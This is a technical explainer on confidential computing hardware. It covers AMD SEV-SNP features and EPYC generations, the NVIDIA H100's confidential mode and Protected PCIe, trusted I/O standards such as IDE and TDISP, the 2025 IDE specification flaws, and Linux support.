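Cloud providers have some control over which firmware version appears in a report. They can install new firmware provisionally and return to the old version if it causes trouble. Until they commit to the update, the signing key corresponds to a version no newer than the committed one. They can also temporarily keep signing with the old key after an update, so that customers have time to fetch the new certificates. The reported version can therefore be older than the installed firmware, but not newer.

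Since late 2022 AMD has offered an alternative to the VCEK, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). AMD derives the key from a seed it keeps for each enrolled cloud provider, and the provider loads the key onto its servers in a form that only the intended chip can unwrap. The host can prevent a VM from using the VCEK. Unlike a VCEK signature, a VLEK signature ties the server to a particular provider, but neither shows who has physical access to the machine.

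### Ciphertext hiding

AMD chose to leave hypervisor reads unchecked. The encryption is deterministic, so a hypervisor that keeps reading a page can watch for repeated values, as AMD acknowledges in its guidance for programmers.

AMD first dealt with this for registers, which the processor saves to memory each time the VM stops. The processor scrambles them with a value that changes at every stop, so unchanged registers look different each time. For the rest of memory, AMD left programmers to write code that avoids repetitions that could reveal data.

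Processors with AMD's Zen 5 cores can hide a VM's ciphertext from host software, which gets a fixed value when it reads the VM's private memory. This stops the ciphertext from leaking information through software reads and brings AMD's protection close to Intel's, which returns zeros. The firmware has to support the feature, and AMD's specification defines a command to check whether it does.

Ciphertext hiding stops programs from reading the ciphertext but does not change the encryption. The processor still sends the ciphertext over the memory bus, where an interposer can record it. Preventing this would require counters like those in the original SGX.

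The hypervisor can also still observe which pages a VM uses. Researchers built a toolkit for analysing such side channels. In its response, *SNPeek*, AMD cited ciphertext hiding and a Zen 5 feature that hides a VM's performance counters. AMD classed the toolkit's techniques as known and outside its threat model.

### EPYC processors since 2024

The fourth-generation EPYC processors, the 9004 and 8004 series, had already moved to 256-bit memory encryption before 2024. For later processors, AMD's overview lists these additions to SEV:

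| Processor | What AMD lists as new |
|---|---|
| EPYC 9005 ("Turin") | Trusted I/O |
| EPYC 8005 | Ciphertext hiding; private performance counters; an RMP divided into segments; hardware for handling a VM's interrupts securely; controls on what the hypervisor can intercept |
| EPYC 9006 ("Venice") | A faster RMP; a stronger root of trust in the PSP, with Caliptra, an open-source security block; post-quantum signatures; mitigations for physical and side-channel attacks |

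Where the table places ciphertext hiding is a little misleading. AMD's response to SNPeek attributes the feature to Zen 5 in general, and the 9005 series also uses Zen 5 cores.

The 9006 series is AMD's newest. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* reports that the version for the largest servers was already in production when AMD announced it, with systems from server makers due in the last quarter of 2026 and a smaller version due in the first half of 2027. It also mentions Device Provenance, a record of the chip's manufacturing history that customers can verify through attestation. The only post-quantum scheme AMD lists is LMS, a hash-based signature method that manufacturers mostly use to sign firmware.

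The physical mitigations may be the most important addition, since AMD still excluded physical attacks from its threat model when it responded to TEE.fail. But AMD's overview doesn't specify which attacks the mitigations address, so there is no basis yet for assuming they would defeat an interposer.

### Instinct GPUs

AMD documents a TEE most clearly for the newest of its Instinct data-centre GPUs, the MI455X. AMD's 2026 white paper on the chip's architecture states that the MI455X supports a TEE with trusted I/O and has an on-chip root of trust. It can also encrypt the links between GPUs, so a confidential VM that uses several GPUs can protect data moving between them. AMD sells the MI455X as part of Helios, a rack of 72 GPUs, and expected large deployments to begin in the second half of 2026.

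Support for confidential computing is less clear in the previous generation. In a brochure for the MI350P card, AMD (2026) advertises "Confidential AI" and promises to protect data in use inside TEEs when the card is paired with an EPYC 9005 processor. The features it lists for the GPU itself are secure startup, proof of identity and encrypted communication between GPUs. These help show that the card is genuine, but they don't establish that it can keep the host from accessing its memory, which a GPU must do to extend a confidential VM.

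Software support is also hard to find. AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.1.0 release notes* (October 2026), which cover the software that runs programs on Instinct GPUs, list several newly supported virtual machine setups, but none is a confidential VM or involves the MI455X. Customers who want a GPU TEE with a longer record of use still need NVIDIA's GPUs, which also work with AMD's confidential VMs.

### A separate processor or a module on the main cores

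Intel and AMD both need a trusted component between the hypervisor and the VMs. Intel uses the TDX module, which runs on the main cores and manages each VM's private page tables. AMD uses the PSP for launch, keys and signing, but leaves page tables to the hypervisor and checks the resulting mappings against the RMP. AMD therefore needs less trusted software for routine memory management, but it relies more on the VM's own operating system, as the validation rule shows.

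The PSP also has an advantage in attestation. It derives its own signing key and has internal memory to work in, whereas Intel's quoting enclave keeps its key in main memory, where attacks like TEE.fail can reach it.

AMD's Platform Security Processor (PSP) reaches main memory through the chip's internal network, and untrusted firmware sets up part of that network. According to Schlüter and colleagues, AMD lets motherboard makers program many of the settings and has the PSP check them, whereas Intel supplies signed modules for each platform. The FABRICKED attack exploited a gap in the PSP's checks. The researchers chose to study AMD because its checking code is easier to examine than Intel's, which is closed and undocumented. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) reports that AMD published the source code of its SEV-SNP firmware for the 9004 series in August 2023.

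## NVIDIA H100: the first commercial GPU with a trusted execution environment

The H100, from NVIDIA's Hopper generation of data-centre GPUs, can keep the host out of its memory and prove to a customer that it is doing so. NVIDIA released this confidential mode for early testing in July 2023 and made it generally available in 2024. Researchers had proposed similar designs for years. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) cites Graviton, a 2018 design that changed the part of the GPU that receives commands. Graviton's developers could test it only in emulation, because outsiders cannot modify NVIDIA's chips.

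NVIDIA's own first attempt was based on a feature for playing protected films, which stops most of the GPU from copying decoded video out of a reserved area of memory. In 2022, Microsoft offered a limited preview of this approach on Azure, using the older A100 GPU. It kept users' data confidential on the GPU but did not protect their code, and Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023) note in *Hopper Confidential Computing* that the accompanying VM was not a confidential VM. The H100 protects code as well as data and works with a confidential VM.

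### Why the GPU needs a confidential VM

A GPU runs only the parts of a program that the CPU sends to it. The application, the libraries of CUDA (NVIDIA's GPU programming platform) and the GPU's driver run on the CPU, inside the customer's VM. The VM holds the data before and after the GPU works on it, and the driver holds the keys that encrypt the traffic between the VM and the GPU. In an ordinary VM, the hypervisor could copy those keys from memory and decrypt the traffic.

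The H100's trusted execution environment depends on a confidential VM running on an Intel or AMD CPU. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the CPU must support TDX or SEV, and NVIDIA recommends SEV-SNP over older versions of SEV. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explain that NVIDIA did not build on SGX because code in an enclave cannot make calls to the operating system, so it cannot use a driver. A confidential VM can contain the whole driver, and most applications run without changes.

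Adding a GPU also gives the host more ways to attack:

- The host may install altered firmware on the card, so the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
- It may switch confidential mode off, but the attestation report records the setting.
- It may take the GPU away from one VM and give it to another in the hope of finding leftover data, so the GPU erases its memory at every reset.
- It may record or alter traffic on the PCIe bus, so the driver and the GPU encrypt what they send and check what they receive.

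### The protected region of GPU memory

In confidential mode, most of the H100's memory becomes what NVIDIA calls the Compute Protected Region. Gu and colleagues give 90% as an example of its share. The rest is unprotected and holds only data that the driver or the GPU has already encrypted, such as commands on their way to the GPU.

One hardware firewall stops the CPU, and therefore the hypervisor, from reaching the protected region over PCIe, and another stops other GPUs from reaching it over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. The GPU's compute engines, which run the customer's programs, cannot use memory outside the region once they have accessed memory inside it, and any attempt raises an error. A bug in a program therefore cannot leak a model's weights into unprotected memory. Copy engines, which move data, can cross the boundary, but the hardware encrypts whatever they take out.

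Unlike the CPUs in earlier sections, the H100 does not encrypt its memory, so data inside the region is in plaintext and protected only by the firewalls. The H100 can rely on them because its high-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of chips sealed in the same package as the processor, rather than removable modules with exposed wires. To read the traffic between memory and processor, an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections while the GPU was running. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's threat model excludes this attack as highly impractical.

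The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has memory chips outside the GPU package. Unlike the H100, it encrypts traffic between the GPU and its memory, according to release notes from NVIDIA (2025).

Nertney and Mandakolathur also list protection against interposers on PCIe and the CPU's memory bus among NVIDIA's goals. NVIDIA can provide the PCIe protection itself, but protecting the memory bus depends on Intel and AMD, which exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

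### The engines

The H100 spreads the work of confidential mode over several small processors and hardware units, which NVIDIA calls engines.

| Engine | Main jobs in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first, from code built into the chip, and checks the next firmware |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Agrees on keys with the driver and carries out its management requests |
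| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Checks and decrypts commands, and wipes memory |
| Copy engines | Move data into and out of the protected region, with built-in encryption |

SEC2 can decrypt and verify data but cannot encrypt it, a limitation that becomes important below.

NVIDIA's public accounts of these engines are not fully consistent. Gu and colleagues found that SEC2 produces attestation reports according to NVIDIA's patents, while the FSP does so according to an NVIDIA presentation. An answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* says that part of the GSP does the signing. Customers have to trust all three engines in any case, because all three belong to the trusted computing base, but the inconsistency makes the design harder for outsiders to review. When a user asked in the thread *About CE and SEC2* how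 SEC2 and the copy engines work together, NVIDIA replied that these are internal names and that it does not document them further.

### Starting the GPU in confidential mode

Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* and Gu and colleagues each describe parts of the startup. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. The host writes the confidential-mode setting to a small memory chip on the card and resets the GPU. The setting takes effect only at a reset, so the host cannot change it while a customer's program is running.
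2. The FSP starts from read-only code inside the GPU. Some boards carry an additional security chip, which checks the FSP's firmware before the FSP's own code checks it again.
3. The GPU's firmware erases the memory, the registers and any old keys, and then sets up the firewalls. Only after that does it open the PCIe connection to GPU memory.
4. The driver in the confidential VM gives the FSP the address of the GSP's first program, along with a hash and a digital signature. The FSP checks the signature and starts the program, which checks and loads the GSP's main firmware.
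5. The driver and the GSP agree on encryption keys.
6. Software in the VM requests an attestation report from the GPU and checks it.
7. The VM marks the GPU as ready, and the driver begins to accept CUDA programs.

The driver package includes the GSP's firmware, which the driver places in unprotected memory for the GPU to fetch. If the host alters the firmware there, the signature check fails. Correctly signed firmware can still have bugs, and NVIDIA may have signed an old version that was later found to be flawed. Attestation covers this case by reporting which versions are running.

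The boot order after the GSP is less clear. According to the forum answer, SEC2 is last in the chain, but the handover from the GSP to SEC2 happens inside the GPU, where Gu and colleagues could not observe it.

Besides on and off, the H100's confidential computing feature has a developer mode, which lets programmers measure an application's performance with the GPU's hardware counters. Full confidential mode disables these counters because they could reveal what a program is doing. In developer mode the GPU is treated as ready from the start, so a customer who skips the attestation check, which fails in this mode, might not notice that the host chose the wrong setting.

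### 44 keys from one secret

The driver and the GSP agree on keys through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets a device prove its identity and set up a secure connection. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method by which two parties can arrive at a shared secret even though others see every message between them. From that secret, according to Gu and colleagues, they derive 44 keys:

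| Engine | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Requests and replies (2), memory transfers (2), reports of memory errors (2) | 6 |
| SEC2 | One encryption key and one signing key each for user programs, for the driver and for memory wiping | 6 |
| Copy engines | Data in each direction, separately for user programs and the driver, on each of eight engines | 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 |

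Nothing needs a key for traffic from SEC2 back to the VM, because SEC2 cannot encrypt.

The GPU allows only one such session between resets. If the driver shuts down, it loses the keys, and the GPU will not set up new ones until a reset has wiped its memory. Otherwise the host could attach the GPU to its own VM and negotiate fresh keys while the first customer's data was still there. Because an ordinary driver may unload when no program is using the GPU, NVIDIA tells operators to keep it loaded permanently.

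### The firewall on the GPU's registers

The host can read and write a GPU's control registers as well as its memory. These registers are small storage locations that configure the GPU and report its status. On the H100, they appear to the CPU as a 16 MB range of addresses. An ordinary server needs this access to manage the card, but a hostile administrator could use it to monitor or reconfigure a customer's GPU.

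Confidential mode blocks host access to most of the window. Gu and colleagues measured this by reading the whole window from the host, four bytes at a time, with confidential mode off and then on. Each pass took about 4.2 million reads.

| Result of a read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
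| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* conference slides (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) summarise this as the firewall hiding 99.78% of the control registers. That figure probably overstates how much the firewall hides, because many addresses may not correspond to any register. A better measure is the drop in readable values in the first row, from roughly 333,000 to 1,042, or more than 99.6%.

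The 1,042 remaining fields may be harmless, since the host needs access to some registers to reset the card and check its health. But NVIDIA doesn't publish what each register does, so the researchers could not rule out that some reveal information about a customer's work. They ask NVIDIA to explain what the fields are for and why the host needs them. Their scan tested only reading, so it doesn't show which registers the host can change.

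NVIDIA also restricted other ways to access the GPU. Many servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians control the machine remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that in confidential mode the controller can obtain only general information about the card's health. The GPU also turns off JTAG, a hardware interface that engineers use for debugging.

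### Attesting the device

Each H100 leaves the factory with a secret identity key fused into the chip and a certificate for that key. At startup, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, so different firmware produces a different key. The GPU then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. AMD's versioned keys serve a similar purpose on its CPUs.

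A program called the verifier, which can run inside the confidential VM, then checks the GPU:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates, from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, so a compromised driver cannot supply a false one.
2. It asks an NVIDIA online service whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain.
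3. It requests the attestation report and checks the signature. The report has room for 64 measurements, covering items such as the firmware, the security fuses, the firewalls and the debugging interfaces.
4. It downloads lists of the expected measurements from NVIDIA, one for the driver and another for the firmware stored on the card. NVIDIA signs these lists too.
5. It compares the two sets of measurements. Any mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

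NVIDIA makes the chip, signs the firmware, publishes the expected values and runs the revocation service. A passing check therefore shows that the GPU matches NVIDIA's records, but it is not an independent assessment of whether the firmware is secure.

The GPU's report also covers only the GPU, so the customer needs the CPU's report to confirm that the driver and its keys are inside a genuine confidential VM. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe Microsoft's plan to combine the two on Azure, in which software in the VM adds the GPU's measurements to a virtual security chip and AMD's hardware attests to that chip. A service needs to tie the two reports together tightly, because attackers have found ways to pass GPU attestation without giving the customer any protection.

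### One tensor, from the VM to the GPU

AI programs store their data in tensors, which are arrays of numbers. Suppose a hospital runs a diagnostic model in a confidential VM and wants the GPU to process a tensor of patient data.

1. The tensor starts in the VM's private memory, which the GPU cannot read.
2. The driver in the VM encrypts the tensor with a key that it shares with one of the GPU's copy engines, and places the result in the bounce buffer. It also computes an authentication tag over the encrypted data.
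3. The copy engine fetches the encrypted tensor over PCIe. It recomputes the tag, and if the two tags differ it reports an error.
4. If they match, the copy engine writes the decrypted tensor to the protected region, and the compute engines work on it in plaintext.
5. The result goes back the same way. A copy engine encrypts it with a different key and places it in the bounce buffer, and the driver decrypts it into private memory.

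The driver and the GPU use AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. For each message it takes a key $K$, the data $m$ and a number $n$ that changes every time, and produces a ciphertext $c$ and a tag $t$:

$$(c, t) = \mathrm{GCM}_K(n, m)$$

Because $n$ changes, sending the same tensor twice produces two unrelated ciphertexts. Intel's and AMD's confidential VMs lack this property because their memory encryption is deterministic.

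The message number also prevents replay. Each end keeps its own count, and the receiver never relies on a number sent with the message. If the host saves message 41 and later delivers it in place of message 42, the copy engine checks it with $n = 42$, the tag doesn't match, and the transfer fails. Traffic between the VM and the GPU is therefore protected against replay, while the VM's main memory is not. The host can still see when a transfer happens and roughly how large it is.

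AES-GCM loses its security if the same key and nonce encrypt two different messages, so an engine cannot use one key forever. NVIDIA's software can replace the keys during a session, and the customer can change how often it does so.

In confidential mode, every byte that crosses the bus needs encryption and an extra copy. For most programs the main effect is lower speed, but some existing programs break. CUDA normally lets a program register ordinary memory so that the GPU can read it directly, and the functions that do this fail in this mode. Direct transfers between the GPU and a network card are also unavailable.

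### What IBM and Ohio State found on six data paths

Besides customer data, the driver and the GPU exchange management requests, error reports and signals that a task has finished. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, examined all of this traffic on an H100 and presented the work at MLSys 2026, a machine-learning systems conference. Much of the software is closed, so they modified NVIDIA's open-source kernel drivers to record what the drivers sent and received. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile host could. They identified six data paths.

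| Data path | What confidential mode protects | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Remote calls between the driver and the GSP | Contents of requests and replies | Message headers and positions in the queue |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | The data | Timing that depends on the size of the transfer |
| Reports of memory errors | The reports | A pointer that moves when an error occurs |
| Unified memory, which moves data between CPU and GPU automatically | Commands and signals, once setup is complete | Queue pointers and signals of the setup channel |
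| Memory wiping | Integrity of the commands | The commands themselves, and the signals that report completion |
| CUDA programs | Unknown | Unknown |

The most serious exposure is in the remote calls the driver makes to have the GSP carry out management tasks. The driver encrypts the contents of each call but leaves its header readable, including a sequence number and a count of the queue slots the message takes up. A count above one identifies the type of call with high accuracy. The host can also see and change the values that tell the receiver which message to read next. It might therefore make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder calls, even though it cannot read or forge them. Gu and colleagues raise this possibility but do not demonstrate such an attack. They recommend encrypting the headers and the queue data too.

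SEC2 wipes the GPU's memory, and the driver signs each wiping command so that the host cannot alter it. Because the SEC2 hardware cannot encrypt, it sends the driver an unprotected signal when it finishes. The host could forge this signal, which might lead the driver to treat memory as clean while it still held a customer's data. The researchers say that NVIDIA needs to explain why SEC2 cannot encrypt. They also found that recent drivers create an encryption key for wiping commands but never use it, which may mean that NVIDIA plans to encrypt the commands later.

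In the unified-memory path, the driver uses one channel to SEC2 to set up 16 pairs of encrypted channels, which it then uses for the actual work. The setup channel contains only fixed commands without secrets, so NVIDIA signs them and leaves them readable. The host can alter the pointers to SEC2's next commands, but SEC2 should reject any commands without a valid signature. The study recommends encrypting these pointers as well.

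The timing leak is milder. The researchers timed 4,394 memory transfers through the GSP over the life of one VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because most of it was the fixed overhead of a remote call, while transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An observer of the call channel could tell large transfers from small ones. Making every call take the same time, or adding random delays, would hide the difference. The error reports pose even less risk, since memory errors are rare and the host learns only that one has occurred.

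The sixth path matters most for most customers because it carries prompts, model weights and the programs that run on the GPU. NVIDIA keeps the CUDA libraries closed, and the study could not establish how well they protect this traffic. The researchers intercepted the libraries' calls to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and matched the keys in those calls to the SEC2 and copy-engine keys. That fits NVIDIA's account of how a tensor travels, but it doesn't show that the software encrypts every small structure that accompanies a tensor, such as the settings for launching a program.

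The reported gaps expose a partial record of the GPU's activity, but no prompts, weights or results. The remote calls and completion signals may also let the host interfere to some extent. Gu and colleagues trace the gaps to older driver code that NVIDIA did not write for a hostile host and now has to update piece by piece. Their slides describe the system as securing bulk data "but not always the context around it". They reported every finding to NVIDIA's security team, but the paper records no reply.

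### Protected PCIe: eight GPUs in one VM

Large AI models do not fit in the memory of a single H100, so companies run them on servers with eight H100s. The GPUs exchange intermediate results over NVLink, through four switch chips called NVSwitches. All this traffic leaves the GPUs' packages, and the original threat model treats it as open to attack.

Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud presented a plan in 2023 for encrypting data sent between GPUs. The sending GPU's copy engine would encrypt the data and write it to a bounce buffer in the unprotected part of the receiving GPU's memory, and the receiving GPU's copy engine would decrypt it into the protected region. This adds delay to every exchange, and GPUs exchange data constantly when an AI model is split over eight of them. The driver releases that followed allowed only one GPU per confidential VM.

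In 2025 NVIDIA made Protected PCIe mode generally available for eight-GPU servers with the H100 or the H200. In this mode, the host assigns all eight GPUs and all four switches to a single confidential VM. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs is still encrypted and passes through bounce buffers, but the GPUs send data to one another over NVLink in plaintext. NVIDIA says in its documentation that the mode "adjusts the security model to trust NVLink data".

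| | Single-GPU confidential mode | Protected PCIe mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware in one VM | One GPU | Eight GPUs and four switches |
| Traffic between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Traffic between GPUs | Not available | Plaintext over NVLink |
| Replacing keys during a session | Yes | No |

Assigning the whole group to one VM makes up for some of the lost protection, because no other customer's GPU is connected to the same switches. According to NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the attestation check also expands to cover the eight GPUs, the four switches and how they connect, so a customer can detect a misconfigured switch.

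A person with physical access to the server could still tap the links. A reply in the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirmed that such an attack could compromise the data, but listed practical obstacles. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that can decode it may be hard to obtain. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, which might slow the links or corrupt data in a way the customer would notice. NVIDIA accepted the risk to meet customer demand, as "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security".

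These obstacles make an attack harder, but none of them is cryptographic. Protected PCIe gives much the same protection as the single-GPU mode to a customer who worries about a cloud provider's software or an administrator logging in remotely. It gives less to a customer whose model runs in a building that the customer has reason to distrust, since anyone who succeeded in tapping the links could read the data without breaking any encryption.

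A second drawback is that the only way to get new encryption keys is to shut down the VM and start it again. NVIDIA warned in its 2025 release notes that someone with control of the host could collect large amounts of data encrypted under the same keys and try to break the keys. If a copy engine uses up its message numbers, the application crashes.

NVIDIA supports Protected PCIe only on air-cooled servers with exactly eight GPUs, and every GPU in the server has to use the same mode. A server can therefore host eight confidential VMs with one H100 each or one VM with all eight, but it can't host a confidential VM with two or four.

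## Trusted I/O: letting a device into a virtual machine's protected memory

The H100 needs a bounce buffer because confidential VMs normally block devices from accessing their private memory. According to AMD (2023), its processors treat a device's memory accesses as if they came from host software. Every transfer therefore requires an extra copy and, for a GPU, encryption in software on the CPU.

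The host can also see the traffic to the registers a VM uses to control a device, so a GPU needs its own protocol to hide commands and results. NVIDIA's protocol for the H100 leaves message headers and some signals exposed.

Trusted I/O lets an attested device read and write a confidential VM's private memory directly. It also makes the device's registers part of that private memory, and hardware at both ends of the PCIe link encrypts the traffic.

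### Three standards: SPDM, IDE and TDISP

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), which the H100 already uses, verifies the device's identity. On the H100, the GPU runs SPDM with the driver. In trusted I/O, a trusted component of the CPU (Intel's TDX module or AMD's PSP) instead opens an encrypted session with security firmware on the device.

Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protects the link by encrypting and authenticating all traffic between the device and the root port, the processor's end of the PCIe connection. The CPU's trusted component and the device establish the link keys through their SPDM session, and only the root port and the device hold them. A PCIe switch or interposer on the link carries only ciphertext, and another card cannot impersonate the trusted one.

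The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) controls how a device enters and leaves a VM's protection. PCI-SIG, the consortium that maintains PCIe, published it in 2022. It applies to interfaces instead of whole cards, because one card can often present itself as several virtual devices for different VMs. Each interface is always in one of four states:

| State | What the host can do | What the device can do |
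|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | Change any setting | Work as an ordinary device, without access to private memory |
| Locked | Nothing that affects the VM's security | Nothing yet, while the VM inspects it |
| Run | Nothing that affects the VM's security | Use the private memory that the VM opens to it |
| Error | Ask for a reset to Unlocked | Nothing until the reset |

Without the Locked state, the host could show the VM a safe configuration and change it after the check. If the host tries to move a locked interface's registers to a different address, for example, the interface enters the Error state.

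### From an untrusted device to direct access

AMD describes the full sequence for SEV-TIO, its version of trusted I/O. The description predates the first processors with the feature, and AMD warns that its products may differ from it.

1. **Session.** The host finds that a card supports TDISP and asks the PSP to take charge of it. The PSP opens an SPDM session with the card and agrees on the IDE keys. The host has to carry the messages between them, because it controls the card's mailbox, but it cannot read or alter them undetected once the session is encrypted.
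2. **Locking.** The host configures the card and assigns one of its interfaces to the VM. The PSP then has the card lock that interface.
3. **Inspection.** The VM obtains the device's certificates, an attestation report and an interface report through the PSP, and checks them.
4. **Registers.** If the device's registers appear where they should, the VM asks the PSP to set the validated bit on those pages. The hypervisor cannot remap them afterwards without causing an exception.
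5. **Run.** The PSP asks the card to move the interface to the Run state.
6. **Memory.** The VM tells the PSP which privilege level the device should have and which page tables apply to it. The PSP writes this into the Secure Device Table, which the hypervisor cannot change, and the device can start using private memory.

In step 3, the VM inspects three things. The certificates identify the device and its manufacturer. The VM can check them against a manufacturer's root certificate that it already holds, or leave the decision to a remote party. The attestation report contains measurements such as hashes of the device's firmware, so the VM can refuse a device with outdated firmware. The interface report lists where the device's registers belong in memory, which lets the VM detect whether the hypervisor has mapped them in the wrong order, left gaps, or substituted another device's registers.

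When the device requests a page of the VM's memory, the request goes to the IOMMU, which translates and checks the addresses that devices use. The IOMMU finds the device's entry in the Secure Device Table, which records the VM and the privilege level. It then makes the same check against the Reverse Map Table (RMP) that the processor makes for the VM's own accesses. Without IDE, a malicious card might send requests under the trusted device's identity.

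SEV-TIO also requires a direct hardware interface between the VM and the IOMMU that the hypervisor does not operate. Hypervisors usually emulate the IOMMU in software and pass the VM's requests on to the hardware. When a VM takes a page back from a device, the IOMMU must discard its cached translation for that page, and a hostile hypervisor could ignore the request.

The hypervisor can take the device away at any time without the VM's agreement, as trusted execution environments generally don't protect against denial of service. The device must erase any of the VM's data it holds before it returns to the Unlocked state, so that the next VM can't read it.

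### Intel TDX Connect and AMD SEV-TIO

Both companies use the same three standards, but they assign the trusted component's role differently:

| | Intel TDX Connect | AMD SEV-TIO |
|---|---|---|
| Component that mediates | TDX module, on the main cores | PSP, a separate processor on the chip |
| Agrees on link keys with the device | TDX module | PSP |
| Holds link keys during use | Root port and device | Root port and device |
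| Controls the device's access to memory | IOMMUs set up through the TDX module | IOMMU, with the RMP and the Secure Device Table |
| First server processors with the hardware | Many Xeon 6 models with P-cores | EPYC 9005 |

Linux leaves the setup of link encryption to the trusted component, although an ordinary driver on the host could do it in principle. *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication* (Williams, 2025) explains why. A confidential VM will later ask that component to confirm that the device can be trusted, and that confirmation cannot rely on the host's claims. Also, only one of the processor architectures has a published way for an operating system to install keys in the root port.

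The host's kernel still passes messages between the VM and the trusted component. According to the Linux kernel's change history (2025), it only transports them and "must not care about the content".

Intel had to extend the TDX module for this role. *PCI/TSM* (Xu, 2026), a set of proposed changes to Linux, describes extensions for long operations that the host can interrupt. Google's reviewers found the live-migration flaw in a similar pause-and-resume operation, so this new code deserves the same scrutiny. AMD's PSP also has to run more code, since it now manages devices as well as VMs.

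### The device's firmware joins the trusted computing base

A device in the Run state can read and write whatever private memory the VM has opened to it, so the customer has to trust the device's hardware and firmware.

A GPU is already part of the trusted computing base, but direct access to protected memory increases the damage a bug in its firmware could do. With a bounce buffer, such a bug can expose only what the driver has sent to the GPU, but with trusted I/O it might expose other parts of the VM's memory, such as the key to an encrypted disk. The VM can reduce this risk by giving the device page tables that cover only the memory it needs. On AMD's processors, the VM can also assign the device a lower privilege level than the VM's operating system.

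The firmware also enforces the TDISP rules. The host's driver still manages the card as a whole, so the card must prevent that driver from interfering with a locked interface. If the card accepted changes while reporting the interface as locked, the VM could not rely on its inspection. The device's manufacturer also defines part of the attestation report's format, so a customer who adds a network card alongside a GPU needs reference values from a second company.

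### Flaws in PCIe link encryption

On 9 December 2025, CERT/CC's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* disclosed three flaws that four Intel employees had found. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws. The flaws were in the specification itself, so products that followed it correctly could still be vulnerable.

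IDE uses AES-GCM, which reliably detects altered packets. The specification was weaker on when a receiver should accept a packet, and for which request. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) gives the cause of each flaw:

- **Order.** The rules on packet order and labelling were too loose, so an attacker on the bus might replay or reorder encrypted packets without detection. The receiver could then act on stale data.
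- **Timeouts.** A read request carries a label that matches it to its answer. After a request timed out, the sender could reuse its label while the old answer was still on its way. That answer could then go to the wrong request, possibly in a different security context.
- **Reassignment.** When a device moved to a new owner, the specification gave too little guidance on changing keys and clearing traffic in transit. Writes from the previous owner's session could take effect in the new one.

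The first and third flaws are failures of freshness, on the link this time instead of in main memory.

AMD gave each flaw a severity score of 1.8 out of 10, because an attacker needs local access, high privileges and conditions that are hard to achieve. The low score is less reassuring for a confidential VM than for an ordinary server with trusted administrators, because the hostile operator in a confidential VM's threat model already has high privileges. IDE also exists partly to stop physical attackers on the link. CERT/CC describes the impact as a loss of integrity, while AMD's notice also mentions confidentiality. Neither reports an actual attack on a confidential VM.

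PCI-SIG responded with a draft change to the specification that tightens the handling of reordered packets. Versions 6.5 and 7.1 will include it, and manufacturers can also apply it to PCIe 5 systems. CERT/CC told manufacturers to correct their products and users to install the firmware updates. Operating systems may not detect an attack, because IDE works below them, so a cloud customer depends on the operator to install the fix.

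SecurityWeek's *Intel, AMD Processors Affected by PCIe Vulnerabilities* reports that Intel listed some Xeon 6 processors as affected. AMD believed that its EPYC 9005 series might be, and was waiting for more details from PCI-SIG. Intel and AMD introduced trusted I/O in these processor families. NVIDIA told CERT/CC that the flaws did not affect its products. More than a dozen other companies, including Arm and Google, had not answered when CERT/CC published its note.

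### Hardware support and shipped support

The processors are well ahead of the software. Linux matters most here because many cloud hosts and confidential VMs run it. Its developers split the work into four phases, which the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Confidential Devices (TEE I/O)* slides set out in December 2025:

| Phase | What it adds | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Device authentication and link encryption, on the host | In Linux for AMD since December 2025; Intel's code still under review in July |
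| 2 | Locking and accepting a device, in the VM | AMD proposed code in February |
| 3 | Direct access to private memory and registers, set up by the host | AMD had host code in its own development tree in February |
| 4 | Attestation of the device's certificates and measurements | Last of the planned phases |

Williams submitted the first phase on 5 December 2025. It entered Linux the next day (pr-tracker-bot, 2025), three days before CERT/CC published the IDE flaws. This phase can protect a server against someone who taps the PCIe link, but it doesn't let the device into private memory, so the VM still needs a bounce buffer.

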